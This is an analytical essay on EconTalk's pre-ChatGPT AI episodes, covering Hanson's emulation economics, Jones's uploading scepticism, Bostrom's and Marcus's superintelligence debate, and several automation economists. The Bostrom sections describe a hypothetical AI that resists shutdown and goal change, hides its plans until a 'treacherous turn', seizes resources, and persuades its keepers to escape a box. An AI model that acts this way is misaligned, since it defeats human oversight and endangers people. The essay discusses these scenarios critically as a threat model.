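# Russ Roberts's EconTalk conversations about AI before ChatGPT, 2014 to 2022

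## EconTalk and Robin Hanson's case for brain emulation, 2011 to 2016

EconTalk is a weekly podcast on which the economist Russ Roberts interviews a guest, usually for about an hour. The Library of Economics and Liberty (Econlib), a free-market economics website, has published it since 2006. In the years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Roberts questioned philosophers, economists and computer scientists about artificial intelligence in several episodes. Some, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, expected machines to outthink people and perhaps endanger them. Others, such as the labour economist David Autor, discussed jobs. These conversations began in January 2011, when the economist Robin Hanson told Roberts that computers might one day run copies of human brains.

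EconTalk is for a general audience. Roberts (2011), in *EconTalk Archives, 2011*, billed it as a talk show about "economics in daily life". That year's guests included academic economists, a writer on fat and sugar, and a journalist who had exposed the fraudulent research linking the MMR vaccine to autism. The slogan is now "Conversations for the Curious". Its archive holds more than 900 episodes, with transcripts and space for listeners' comments.

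Roberts was at George Mason University in Virginia in 2011 and later moved to Stanford's Hoover Institution and Shalem College in Jerusalem. He favours free trade and small government, and he works in the tradition of Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century Scottish founder of economics, and Friedrich Hayek, the twentieth-century Austrian economist. He wrote a book about Smith, *How Adam Smith Can Change Your Life*, which he discussed with Y Combinator (2019). Hayek held that the knowledge an economy depends on is spread among millions of people, and that order can emerge without anyone planning it. Roberts devoted an episode to Hayek's life and ideas a week after the Hanson interview. He shares Hayek's suspicion of anyone who claims to trace one cause through a complex system. In another episode that month, he and the economist Steve Fazzari discussed how anyone could tell whether the American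 stimulus package of 2009 had worked.

### Hanson's argument

In the EconTalk episode of 3 January 2011, which ran to 97 minutes, Roberts and Robin Hanson discussed the technological singularity. Futurists use the term in several ways, and Hanson uses it to mean a sudden, large rise in the rate of economic growth caused by a new technology. Hanson was a colleague of Roberts at George Mason and had been on the programme twice before, in 2007 on health and in 2008 on signalling, according to George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*.

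Hanson started from economic history. Steve Hsu, a physicist who had listened to the interview, quoted the figures from one of Hanson's papers in his blog post *The Singularity and economic history* (2011). About ten thousand humans or human-like ancestors lived two million years ago and about four million humans ten thousand years ago, a doubling roughly every 225,000 years. Once people took up farming, their number doubled about every 900 years. Until the industrial revolution, population kept pace with wealth and most people stayed near subsistence, so population is a rough measure of the economy's size. Since then, wealth has grown faster than population, and over the past century world output has doubled about every 15 years. Farming therefore made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it 60 times faster again.

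Hanson asked what a third jump of the same kind would look like. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quoted, he put the new doubling time at somewhere between a week and a month. In the interview it was two weeks. Turned into annual rates, the figures look like this:

| Economy | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 225,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 900 years | 0.08% |
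| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% |
| After a 60-fold jump | 3 months | 16-fold |
| After a 250-fold jump | about 3 weeks | about 100,000-fold |
| Hanson's figure in the interview | 2 weeks | about 67 million-fold |

The last line follows from 26 doublings in a year, since 2 to the power of 26 is about 67 million. The fall in doubling time from 15 years to two weeks is nearly 400-fold, which is larger than the precedents. That hardly matters to a listener wondering whether ordinary life would survive the change. A more serious problem is that the pattern consists of only two jumps, too few to predict whether or when a third will come, and Hanson himself called the data for the earliest period scarce.

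The change would also come quickly. Hanson estimated that if it came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear break from normal fluctuations, and within two more years it might grow a million-fold.

Hanson could estimate the size of the jump from history, but not its cause. He proposed that the cause would be brain emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Emulation requires scans fine enough to record the brain's cells and their connections, models of how each kind of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a computer big enough to run the whole model. Hanson argued that it does not require a theory of thought, because if every part behaves correctly and the parts are connected correctly, the whole must behave correctly too,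 even if nobody can explain how.

Hsu agreed that this was the likeliest route to AI. Evolution has packed a huge amount of information into the brain, and repeating evolution's search would take far more computing than running the result, so the best hope was to copy the brain. But he thought emulation might well take longer than 50 years, even though computers would be powerful enough by then. Hanson replied under the post that if the cell models came last, the transition would be more disruptive, presumably because the scans and cheap computers would already be available.

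Emulation would speed up growth by making workers cheap to copy. A country can build machines quickly but needs about twenty years to raise and train a person, and a shortage of people limits what the machines can produce. An emulation is software, so its owner could train it once and then make as many copies as the available hardware can run. The workforce could then grow as fast as factories produce computers.

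Wages would then fall towards the cost of running one more copy. Total output would be enormous, but a growing share of it would go to the owners of capital (the computers, buildings and land that the copies use). People with savings could live very well, but those with only their labour to sell would need support from others to do the same. Hanson nonetheless defended this world as a good one.

### Roberts's objections: mind and wages

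Roberts said during the interview, "This may all sound crazy but Robin makes it actually sound plausible." Hanson quotes the remark in *Roberts On Robots*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, along with the two points on which Roberts still disagreed. The post is one party's account of the dispute, though it quotes Roberts directly.

Roberts doubted that a brain is nothing but its physical parts, an assumption he called reductionist and controversial. He added: "Being a religious person I'm capable of imagining something that is not observable." Hanson answered that scientists know brains consist of cells that send signals to each other and are made of the same stuff as everything else. He said scientists also understand well how such parts interact locally.

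Suppose Roberts is right and a mind has some non-physical ingredient. This threatens Hanson's economic forecast only if the ingredient affects what a person says and does. In that case, a model of the cells alone will behave differently from the original, and engineers will notice that their emulation has failed. Otherwise, the emulation will do the person's job equally well, whatever it may lack inside. A commenter on Overcoming Bias similarly observed that Hanson's case depends only on getting the right outputs for given inputs, not on what minds are made of. Nothing in the remarks Hanson quoted gives a reason to think the missing ingredient would affect behaviour. Roberts's doubt has more force against Hanson's claim that the new world would be a good one, because a world of busy machines with no inner life would be worth much less than a world of people.

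Roberts, himself an economist, disagreed with Hanson about wages. Hanson argued that when a supplier can provide almost any quantity of something and the cost of providing it drops fast, the price drops too. He guessed that Roberts would accept this for computer memory, but Roberts would not accept it for labour, just as he did not believe that cheap immigrant workers lower wages. Hanson then asked him to imagine trillions of immigrants waiting offshore, all willing to work for a dollar an hour. If the country let in as many as employers wanted, he said, wages would surely fall to a dollar an hour.

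Roberts replied that "complementary types of labor" would gain, and that the "complicated secondary effects" ruled out any simple conclusion. Economists call a machine a substitute for a worker if it does the same task, and a complement if it makes the worker's task more valuable. The same machine can substitute for one worker and complement another.

An invented example shows where Roberts and Hanson disagree. A product sells for $60 and takes one hour of task A and one hour of task B. Two people each do one task and earn $30. Then a machine does A for $1, leaving as much as $59 for the hour of B. The worker who used to do A can switch to B, if the skill is not too hard to learn, and the pair can make two products in the time they used to take to make one. The extra supply may lower the price, but as long as it stays above $31, an hour of B pays more than it did before, so Roberts is right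 up to this point.

If machines can also do B for $1, no employer will pay a person more than $1 for an hour of either task, and competition between sellers brings the price of the product down towards its new cost of $2. No human task is left for the machines to complement. An hour's pay of $1 still buys half of a $2 product, just as $30 bought half of a $60 one. But it would probably buy much less housing, food and fuel, because these also depend on land and energy. Cheap labour cannot increase the supply of those as easily, and the owners of the machines will be bidding for them too.

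Under Hanson's premise, every task is like B, because an emulation, given a robot body where the job requires one, could do whatever the person it was copied from could do. Roberts's reply is a good answer to the prediction that machines will take over many tasks. But when machines can do every task, his reply works only if customers insist on a human being for some services or the machines stay expensive for a long time.

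Hanson thought the wage question was "just an application of standard econ theory" and asked other economists to weigh in. He later added links to replies from two of them, Karl Smith and Nick Rowe, and to a post by Hsu that did not discuss wages. Another economist, Eli Dourado, briefly mentioned the episode in *The behavioral economics of strong AI* and took its latter part to be about the plummeting value of labour.

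Some of the sharper responses came from ordinary readers. One on Overcoming Bias pointed out that wages had not dropped when machines replaced human muscle around 1900, nor, it seemed, when computers took over clerical work in the 1980s. This fits Roberts's view, but those machines left people plenty of other things to do, so the record is weak evidence about machines that would not. The same reader doubted that voters would let the owners of robots keep all the gains, since property depends on laws and laws can change. Another reader pointed out that more workers make each worker poorer only if something they work with becomes scarce, and advised Hanson to tell Roberts what that would be. Land and energy are the obvious candidates. A listener who commented on the notice at Econlib (2011) offered a precedent from Hanson's own account of history, which was that early farmers seem to have been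 shorter and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. Farming sped up growth but left people poorer because it let them multiply. Hanson expected something similar of emulations, which could multiply far faster.

### *The Age of Em* and the case against uploading

Hanson turned the argument into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016, using "em" as short for a brain emulation. In it, he assumes that cheap emulations exist and applies ordinary economics and other established social science to the society that would follow. He defended this approach by arguing that economists already study past and distant societies whose technology differs from their own.

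The world economy in the book doubles about every month, according to the notes to Economic Rockstar's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em*, a February 2016 podcast interview. That is a 180-fold speed-up, which is within the range of the two historical jumps, while the two-week doubling time from 2011 was outside it. Competition among ems drives wages to subsistence, and humans retire while ems do their work. According to the publisher's summary, which Economic Rockstar (2016) reprinted for a second interview, cheap ems will arrive "within perhaps a century". David Wescott, who profiled Hanson for the *Chronicle Review* that October, watched him give a lecture that showed a picture of a vast futuristic city beside a human castaway on a tiny desert island.

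Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, reviewed Hanson's book for Econlib and accepted the technology for the sake of argument. He still disliked the result because he found the reasoning from that premise not very rigorous. This criticism is awkward for Hanson because his claim to be doing more than science fiction depends on that reasoning.

Hanson gave dozens of interviews about the book, but none appears among the EconTalk episodes from 22 February to 12 September 2016. Roberts's listeners heard the opposite case on 4 April 2016 from Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield and a critic of transhumanism, the movement that hopes to transform human existence radically through technology. Jones wrote in *Against transhumanism*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, that he and Roberts talked for over an hour about brain uploading, emergence in physics, biology and economics,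 and innovation. Jones insisted that radical innovation needs government, which put him at odds with Roberts's preference for free markets.

Jones had published his full argument two years earlier, in Soft Machines' *Your mind will not be uploaded*. Unlike Roberts's doubt of 2011, it relies only on known physics. Jones is willing to call the brain a computer, but thinks it is so unlike man-made computers that the comparison is misleading. He denies that anybody alive today will be uploaded. He is less sure about whether uploading could ever happen, but he is sceptical.

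The first difficulty Jones raised was scanning the brain. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and at least a hundred trillion connections between them. Only an electron microscope can resolve the finest of the connecting fibres, and it works on thin slices. Researchers at the time had mapped the complete wiring of one animal, a worm with some 300 neurons. Jones thought they would probably map a dead human brain within decades, but the map would leave out the electrical state of the living brain and what its molecules were doing at the moment of death.

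Jones then argues that a mobile phone's processor is easy to simulate because engineers designed its circuits so that atomic differences between chips do not disturb the ones and zeros. A simulation can therefore ignore the atoms. Nobody designed the brain, and its activity constantly rebuilds its own hardware as connections strengthen, weaken and change. All of this happens through protein molecules that change shape in response to their surroundings. Jones concludes that the molecule is the basic unit of information processing in living things, and that a true simulation of the brain would have to work at that scale, far beyond any computer in prospect. He speculates that the random jostling of molecules may come from quantum physics, which could make exact simulation impossible in principle.

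After Jones reviewed *The Age of Em*, Hanson responded on Overcoming Bias with *Reply to Jones on Ems*, in which he called the argument generic scepticism. Bones, lungs and muscles are also made of molecules, and nobody designed them either, he argued, yet engineers build working replacements without modelling the molecules. Evolution does produce modular designs, because a system that processes signals has to shield them from its other physical details. Some programmable chips also rewire themselves as they run. Randomness is easy to imitate, and most people who think ems are possible already expect scans to record chemistry as well as shape. Hanson's best evidence was that 200,000 people were then hearing through artificial ears.

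Artificial ears show that engineers can replace one channel into the brain while ignoring its molecules, but not that they can do the same for memory and learning, where the changes Jones describes take place. Whether a few measurable numbers can stand in for the molecular state of each connection is an experimental question, and neither man had the evidence to answer it. Hanson's forecast also sets a lower bar than Jones did, because an employer would need only a copy that does the job. Jones asked for a copy that would predict a particular person's future behaviour and convince an observer of that person's identity.

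Jones's case applies only to copying brains. A machine that learned to do human work in some other way would not need a brain scan or a model of a synapse, and there would still be the question Roberts and Hanson had argued over, of what people could earn alongside it.

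## Nick Bostrom and Gary Marcus on superintelligence, December 2014

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at the University of Oxford, thought that a machine much cleverer than people could wipe them out, and his argument did not depend on anyone learning to copy a brain. He discussed it with Roberts on 1 December 2014, a few months after publishing *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Two weeks later Roberts interviewed Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, who shared some of the worry but thought such machines were a long way off.

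In *EconTalk Archives, 2014*, Roberts summarised Bostrom as claiming that once machines far exceed human intelligence, they will threaten human existence unless people act now to reduce the risk. In their 69-minute conversation, Roberts and Bostrom discussed how likely the worst outcomes were, how to avoid them, and what such machines would mean for jobs and human flourishing. Bostrom makes the full argument in his book.

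Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and has more than 200 publications, according to *Letter from Utopia*, an interview about his book *Superintelligence*. Brundage (2015) wrote that most earlier work on the long-term risks of AI had consisted of conference papers, edited volumes and books by journalists, and found *Superintelligence* clearer and more rigorous than any of it. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter, and the day after the EconTalk interview the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) complained that people form opinions on the subject too quickly, reduce it to a familiar cliché, or start talking about science fiction films.

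### How machines might overtake people

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect, most probably a machine, that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. He considers several routes to it. Programmers could build an AI that is not closely modeled on any particular brain, or engineers could emulate a brain, as Hanson expected. Parents could screen embryos for genes linked to intelligence, and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten would add about 11 or 12 IQ points. Implants could link brains to computers, and better networks could make groups of people smarter without changing anyone's brain.

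Bostrom expected machines to go furthest because biology limits the alternatives. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2014 ran through about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull, and programmers can copy and edit software. If Jones was right that nobody will ever upload a mind, that rules out only one route to superintelligence.

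Bostrom's formula for the speed of the change is simple. The rate at which a machine's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it, which he calls optimisation power, divided by the difficulty of improving it further, which he calls recalcitrance. People supply the effort at first. Past a certain point the machine does most of the work itself, and then each gain in its intelligence adds to the effort. Suppose that effort grows in proportion to intelligence and that the first doubling of intelligence takes a year. The next few doublings then depend on what happens to the difficulty:

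| With each doubling, further improvement becomes | First five doublings | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Half as difficult | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months | About 23 months |
| Neither easier nor harder | 1 year each | 5 years |
| Twice as difficult | 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years | 31 years |

In the first case, all later doublings together would take less than another month. Real machines would hit physical limits before then, but perhaps only after they had far surpassed people.

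Bostrom gave several reasons why the difficulty might be low around the human level. Developers could quickly move a promising program onto many more computers. A machine that could read with understanding could absorb a library in a short time. A project might lack only one idea, and its machine would go from useless to brilliant once someone found it. He concluded that the change would probably be explosive when it came. None of these reasons is a measurement, though. In many fields research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and the bottom row of the table would give governments decades to respond.

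The speed of the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence matters because it determines whether anyone could catch up with the leader. Competing projects are often a few months or a few years apart. If the climb takes decades, rivals can copy or steal the leader's methods on the way. If it takes a week, the leader may finish before the next project starts. The winner would then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. But the United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to dominate the world. Bostrom replied that human governments have scruples, internal quarrels and a fear of losing what they already have, while a machine with a single goal might have none of these.

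Hanson, who forecast growth at least as dramatic, had argued against this view in a 2008 blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He expected many firms to trade and copy one another's improvements, so the whole economy would speed up together and no project could pull far ahead. Bostrom's case for an unstoppable first mover depends on one project producing most of its improvements itself, which is not how most industries have worked.

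### From paperclips to catastrophe

Speed alone would make a machine powerful but not dangerous, so Bostrom based his argument for the danger on two further claims. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

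His best-known example is a machine that runs a paperclip factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. While it is weak, it does what its owners hoped, finding cheaper wire, adjusting the machinery and wasting less. Greater intelligence would help it make more paperclips, so it accepts every upgrade and looks for ways to upgrade itself. Eventually it works out that the owners will want to stop at some number, and that they would switch it off or change its goal if they knew its plans. Any of these would mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps behaving well and lets them trust it with more money, computers and contacts.

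In Bostrom's scenario, the machine stops cooperating only when nobody can stop it any more, which he calls the treacherous turn. It then takes over mines, power stations and farmland to make wire and more factories. People get in its way, and their bodies contain atoms it can use. They die because it takes the land and energy they depend on, which can happen even if the machine is not conscious and does not hate them.

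Bostrom found that limiting the goal, for example to making exactly one million paperclips, might not help. The machine could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it could keep taking resources to build sensors and computers to check the count. A programmer could tell it to stop once it was 95% sure. That would remove this reason to continue, but a huge project might still satisfy the instruction as well as a small one, and the machine would have no reason to choose the small one.

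In Bostrom's view, an intelligent machine could understand that people think paperclips are pointless and have no reason to care, although many people's first reaction is that it would come to agree with them. Similarly, people can know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it led to children, and still use contraception. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence guarantees decency. But orthogonality concerns what is possible, so it cannot show that engineers are likely to build such a machine. The story also requires that the machine be able to plan years ahead and hide its plans before anyone notices that something is wrong with its goal. If these abilities arrive gradually, there may be clumsy attempts first, and people could learn from them.

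### The odds of the worst case

Roberts's summary of the interview lists the likelihood of the worst scenarios as its first topic. In the book, Bostrom called catastrophe the plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion but gave no probability. He did cite a survey that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller had conducted of AI researchers and others interested in the subject, to which 170 of 549 people replied. The median respondent gave an even chance that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad long-run result at about one in three. Some of them had attended conferences on machine superintelligence, and people who do so are more likely than others to think it matters. Still, a danger that could kill everyone can deserve attention even if its probability is well below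 one in three.

Some critics doubt that intelligence gives so much power. In *Superintelligence*, a talk published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagined Hawking trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier, a task in which his intellect would not help him much. Cegłowski also recalled the Australian soldiers who fought emus with machine guns in the 1930s and lost. Bostrom instead compared species, noting that people are weaker than gorillas but that the survival of gorillas now depends on what people do, because of a fairly small difference in brains.

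Both comparisons leave something out. Humans' power over gorillas came not just from thinking but from thousands of years of accumulating tools, institutions and knowledge, much of it by trial and error. A follower of Hayek might add that much useful knowledge concerns particular places and people and can't be deduced from first principles. Having to acquire all this would slow a new superintelligence down. But it would begin with everything people have written, and it could run many copies of itself, hire people and take part in markets to learn the rest. Cegłowski's objection is much stronger against a takeover within hours or days than against one that takes years.

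Belief in a future all-powerful mind also invites comparison with religion. Roberts had told Hanson in 2011 that he was religious. Two weeks before the Bostrom episode, Lanier warned in *The Myth Of AI* that religions have often made people serve a deity for the benefit of its priests. He thought talk of AI had a similar effect on the people whose work goes into it, such as the translators whose texts are used to train translation programs. His complaint was about who gets the credit and the money, so Bostrom could accept all of it without changing his forecast.

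The philosopher John Danaher made a more precise comparison in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Some atheists argue that a good God would not allow apparently pointless suffering. Sceptical theists reply that God's mind is so far beyond ours that our failure to see a point doesn't show there is none. Danaher found the same reasoning in the treacherous turn. If a safe machine passes a safety test 99 times out of 100, and a dangerous one that hides its aims also passes 99 times, passing gives no evidence of which kind a machine is. Taken far enough, this reasoning would make it impossible to learn from any machine's good behaviour.

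Danaher is right that the argument has a drawback, but it applies only to machines able to recognise a test and motivated to deceive. Tests of weaker machines are still informative, and engineers can look inside a computer for signs of hidden plans, which believers cannot do with God. Bostrom's point is best read as a warning against relying on good behaviour alone.

### The control problem

The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. Bostrom divided the possible solutions into limiting what the machine can do and choosing its goals.

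The simplest limit is a box, meaning a computer with no internet connection and a single screen for answers. Developers could also restrict its hardware, or install tripwires that shut it down if it attempts something suspicious. Gans, in *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence*, found this familiar as an economist because he thought the book was basically about regulation and its unintended consequences. He pointed out that someone always has a key to the box. The machine could offer that person a cure for a sick child or a fortune on the stock market, or simply be very persuasive. A tighter box would be safer, but the machine is useless if nobody may listen to it, and its owners will be under pressure to loosen the rules if a competitor's machine is making money.

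Bostrom thought limits on the machine could help for a while, but that it would eventually need the right goals, which are harder to write down than they seem. A machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If told to make them happy instead, it might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. He used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine satisfies the wording of a goal in a way its makers would hate. Even if the machine knew they would hate the result, it would still pursue the goal they wrote.

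Bostrom preferred to have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Programmers would then not need to settle every moral question in advance. They would still have to express the instruction in code and decide whose wishes count, and people might go on disagreeing however much they learned. Bostrom did not claim to have solved these problems, and he argued for starting early because they are so hard. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, he suggested that funders could pay talented people to work on AI safety for two years without telling them what to do, and then see what they had achieved.

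### Jobs and human flourishing

Roberts had argued against Hanson that cheap machines would make some kinds of human labour more valuable. Bostrom answers this argument in his book with the history of the horse. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, but cars and tractors later replaced them, and the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s.

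Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own shares in the companies that make the machines. Like Hanson, Bostrom expected people with even a little capital to live very well and the rest to need support. This answers Roberts's objection about wages but raises a political question about who owns the machines and whether those owners pay tax. It also assumes that the control problem has a solution, since shares would not guarantee anyone an income from machines that their makers could not control.

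Bostrom worried about a future economy full of machines that invent and trade but have no experiences, which he called "a Disneyland without children". When he returned to EconTalk in 2024 for *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work (with Nicholas Bostrom)*, he was optimistic that people could thrive without jobs.

### Marcus on why it would take longer

In his 58 minutes with Roberts, Marcus argued that truly transformative machines were still a long way away, and that the exponential improvements so far had been in hardware, not software. He had nothing against trying to build thinking machines. TEDxCERN's *Gary F. Marcus* describes him as wanting "to build a human mind from scratch", and he co-founded a machine learning company, Geometric Intelligence.

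Hardware had certainly improved, and the largest chips of 2014 had about a million times as many transistors as those of 1974. Conversational programs had improved far less since ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist in 1966 by turning people's statements into questions. But some software was improving fast. In the yearly ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, the winner's error rate fell from about 26% in 2011 to under 7% in 2014. Marcus could reply that labelling photographs is far easier than understanding what is happening in them. But the winning programs used methods that got better with more computing power, so progress in software is less separate from progress in hardware than his argument requires.

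Marcus and Bostrom were closer on dates than they may have sounded. The introduction to *Super Intelligence*, a Philosophy 24/7 interview with Bostrom, calls it "quite possible" that superintelligence will arrive within a generation or two. In his book, Bostrom thought that his survey's respondents had given too little weight to later dates. His argument needed superintelligence to be possible within decades, which Marcus did not rule out.

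Slow progress in software might even make things worse. If computers keep improving while researchers lack a key idea, a lot of spare computing power will be available when someone finds it. Bostrom called this a hardware overhang and gave it as a reason to expect a sudden jump. Marcus's argument therefore supports a later arrival, but it doesn't show that progress would be slow after that.

Marcus and Roberts also discussed "big data", the practice of searching huge collections of records for patterns, and its reliance on correlations. That April Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had pointed out in the *New York Times* that the American murder rate and the market share of Internet Explorer both fell sharply between 2006 and 2011. A program could use one to predict the other, but reducing the browser's use would not prevent murders. A week after the Marcus episode, Roberts discussed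 the same difficulty in economics with the econometrician Joshua Angrist, who told him that better research design had made it easier to find causes in data. Roberts challenged this claim.

To carry out its plan, the machine in the paperclip story must predict the effects of actions nobody has taken before, and correlations in old records are a poor guide to those. Marcus's criticism is therefore a reason to think that the systems of 2014 could not have done what Bostrom feared, but it does not rule out that later systems could. Marcus took the criticism further in Mindscape's *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*, arguing that the features that make neural networks powerful also keep them from developing robust common sense. He wanted to combine neural networks with systems that work with explicit symbols. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientist Melanie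 Mitchell later raised related doubts on EconTalk.

Marcus thought people should start preparing early, even if the danger was distant. In a 2013 *New Yorker* essay, he had written that if machines became able to improve themselves, nobody could simply dismiss the risk that they would outwit people in a contest for resources. He told Roberts that programmers should raise their standards to reduce mistakes that would be catastrophic in an advanced AI. Bostrom agreed about starting early, but he worried mainly about mistakes in the specification itself. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, which would catch many bugs. But the paperclip machine does meet its specification, so a proof would not reveal the problem. Better programming would still help contain such a machine, because software with fewer errors gives it fewer ways to escape.

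## Guests on automation and machine learning, 2014 to 2022

Eight weeks before the Bostrom interview, Roberts discussed the future of ordinary work with David Autor, a labour economist at MIT. James Bessen and Kevin Kelly, who came on the programme in 2016, were also interested in jobs. That year Susan Athey talked about what economists can learn from data, and Pedro Domingos spoke enthusiastically about machine learning. Rodney Brooks in 2018 and Melanie Mitchell in 2020 thought the enthusiasm had gone too far. None of these seven guests came on the programme to warn that AI might wipe out humanity.

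### Autor on what people cannot explain

In EconTalk's *David Autor on the Future of Work and Polanyi's Paradox* (2014), Autor drew on the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but cannot put into explicit rules. A programmer who writes every rule by hand can automate bookkeeping, because a bookkeeper can explain each step. Autor's examples of tasks that nobody can explain step by step include cracking an egg on the rim of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph. The idea suits Roberts's outlook, since Hayek also thought that much useful knowledge never gets written down.

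Autor had compared this idea with employment figures in a paper he presented to central bankers that August. If computers can do only what people can explain, they should mainly replace workers who follow set procedures, many of whom earn middling wages. Managers and professionals rely on judgement and persuasion, while cleaners, cooks and care workers rely on eyesight, dexterity and dealing with people, so both groups should be safer. American employment did shift this way. Sales, office, production, repair and machine-operating jobs fell from nearly 60% of employment in 1979 to about 46% in 2012, while the shares of jobs at both ends of the wage scale grew.

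Autor thought computers explained only part of the change in the labor market. Growth in the best-paid occupations slowed after 2000, even though computers should have kept making professionals more valuable. He suspected that the end of the dotcom boom and competition from China also contributed.

He added a condition to the argument about wages that Roberts had used against Hanson. A machine that complements a worker raises that worker's pay only if other people cannot easily take up the same job. Computers do not clean offices, but cleaners' wages stay low because almost anyone can learn the work quickly.

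Engineers can sometimes work around the lack of explicit rules by simplifying a machine's surroundings. Amazon's warehouse robots carried whole shelves across a prepared floor to workers who picked out the goods. Google's experimental cars compared what their sensors detected with detailed maps that people had corrected by hand, so in Autor's view they drove on maps more than on roads. Engineers can also let a machine learn a task from examples. Autor thought the results were still inconsistent, sometimes uncannily good and sometimes baffling.

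He expected many middle-skill jobs, such as medical technician and skilled trade jobs, to survive in the coming decades because they combine technical training with common sense and adaptability. He told Roberts that the gains from more productive machines would ultimately go to people, and the two ended the interview by discussing which people would receive them. Later, on Pitchfork Economics, he argued that AI could even help rebuild routes into the middle class if people shared its gains broadly.

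### Domingos on learning from examples

Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, had far more faith in machine learning, which builds software by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. In the EconTalk episode *Pedro Domingos on Machine Learning and the Master Algorithm* (9 May 2016), he stressed that such software keeps improving. Machine learning offers a way round Polanyi's problem, because people who cannot explain how they recognise a face can still supply thousands of labelled photographs.

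A simple spam filter counts words in emails that people have already sorted, say 500 spam and 500 genuine. If "prize" appears in 100 of the spam emails and 5 of the genuine ones, it multiplies the odds of spam by 20. If "invoice" appears in 10 spam emails and 50 genuine ones, it divides the odds by 5. When a new email contains both words and the program treats them as independent clues, the odds that it is spam are 20 divided by 5, or four to one. Nobody has to write rules describing what spammers usually say, and users give the program more examples to count when they correct its mistakes.

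More data helps because small counts are unreliable. If only five genuine emails contain "prize", chance could easily have made the count two or nine. But the typical error in such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. A bigger advantage of a huge collection is that the program can use rare words and word combinations that a small collection would hardly contain.

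In *The Master Algorithm*, a talk on his book of the same name, Domingos described a race among leading laboratories to invent a single master algorithm. He argued that such an algorithm, if one exists, could derive all the world's knowledge from data. He called machine learning "a technology that builds itself" in a passage that Ricochet, an American podcast network, used to introduce him.

Data alone cannot determine which general rule a learning program should use. The numbers 2, 4 and 8 fit a rule that doubles each time, which gives 16 next, but they also fit a rule that adds 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. The program therefore needs assumptions that favor some rules over others before it is given any data. Domingos accepted this in his book and hoped that a few general assumptions would be enough for the real world. The success of spam filters does not settle whether they are, which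 is an empirical question.

Domingos also wrote in the book that an AI with the master algorithm had zero chance of taking over the world, because computers have no will of their own and pursue the goals people give them. That hardly answers Bostrom, whose paperclip machine also pursues a goal people gave it. Domingos was more worried that people already let computers make important decisions that the computers were still too stupid to make well.

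### Bessen and Kelly on wages and new work

If machines can learn from examples, they can take over more tasks, and it matters more whether workers gain from new technology. James Bessen, an economist who had once run a software company, argued that workers do gain, but that higher productivity often takes years to raise wages. He made this argument in EconTalk's *James Bessen on Learning by Doing* (2016), which came out two weeks after the Domingos episode.

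Bessen's main example was weaving. Edmund Cartwright invented the power loom in 1785, but Bessen told Lee (2011), in *James Bessen on the Great Stagnation*, that the looms took a couple of decades to enter production on any substantial scale, and that standardising the knowledge of how to run, repair and modify them took a couple more. Weavers arrived at the factory without skills but learned important ones on the job. In many other accounts, the power loom replaced skilled craftsmen with unskilled factory hands almost at once.

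According to a review on Bessen's website, Research on Innovation, a weaver using an early power loom made 2.5 times as much cloth per hour as one using a handloom. Eighty years later, a power-loom weaver made 50 times as much. Most of the gain therefore came after the invention, as output per hour rose another 20-fold, or about 3.8% a year. These figures do not separate the effects of better looms from those of better weavers, so they cannot show how much of the rise was due to skill.

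Bessen attributes the delay in wage growth to a lack of standards. When each mill has its own machines and methods, a weaver's experience is worth little to other employers, so her mill doesn't have to pay extra to keep her. Once mills use similar looms, they can all use an experienced weaver and have to compete for her. In *Learning by Doing*, Bessen (2015) applied this explanation to computers. The median American wage had stagnated for three decades, and he thought it could rise if workers acquired the new skills.

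The handloom weavers did much worse. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how power looms displaced several hundred thousand skilled, well-paid artisans within a few decades. Fewer factory workers replaced them, for lower pay and in dangerous conditions. Both accounts can be true, since Bessen's explains why people inside the mills eventually earned more, and the artisans were mostly outside them. The gains also took a generation to arrive, too late to help weavers who lost their living in middle age.

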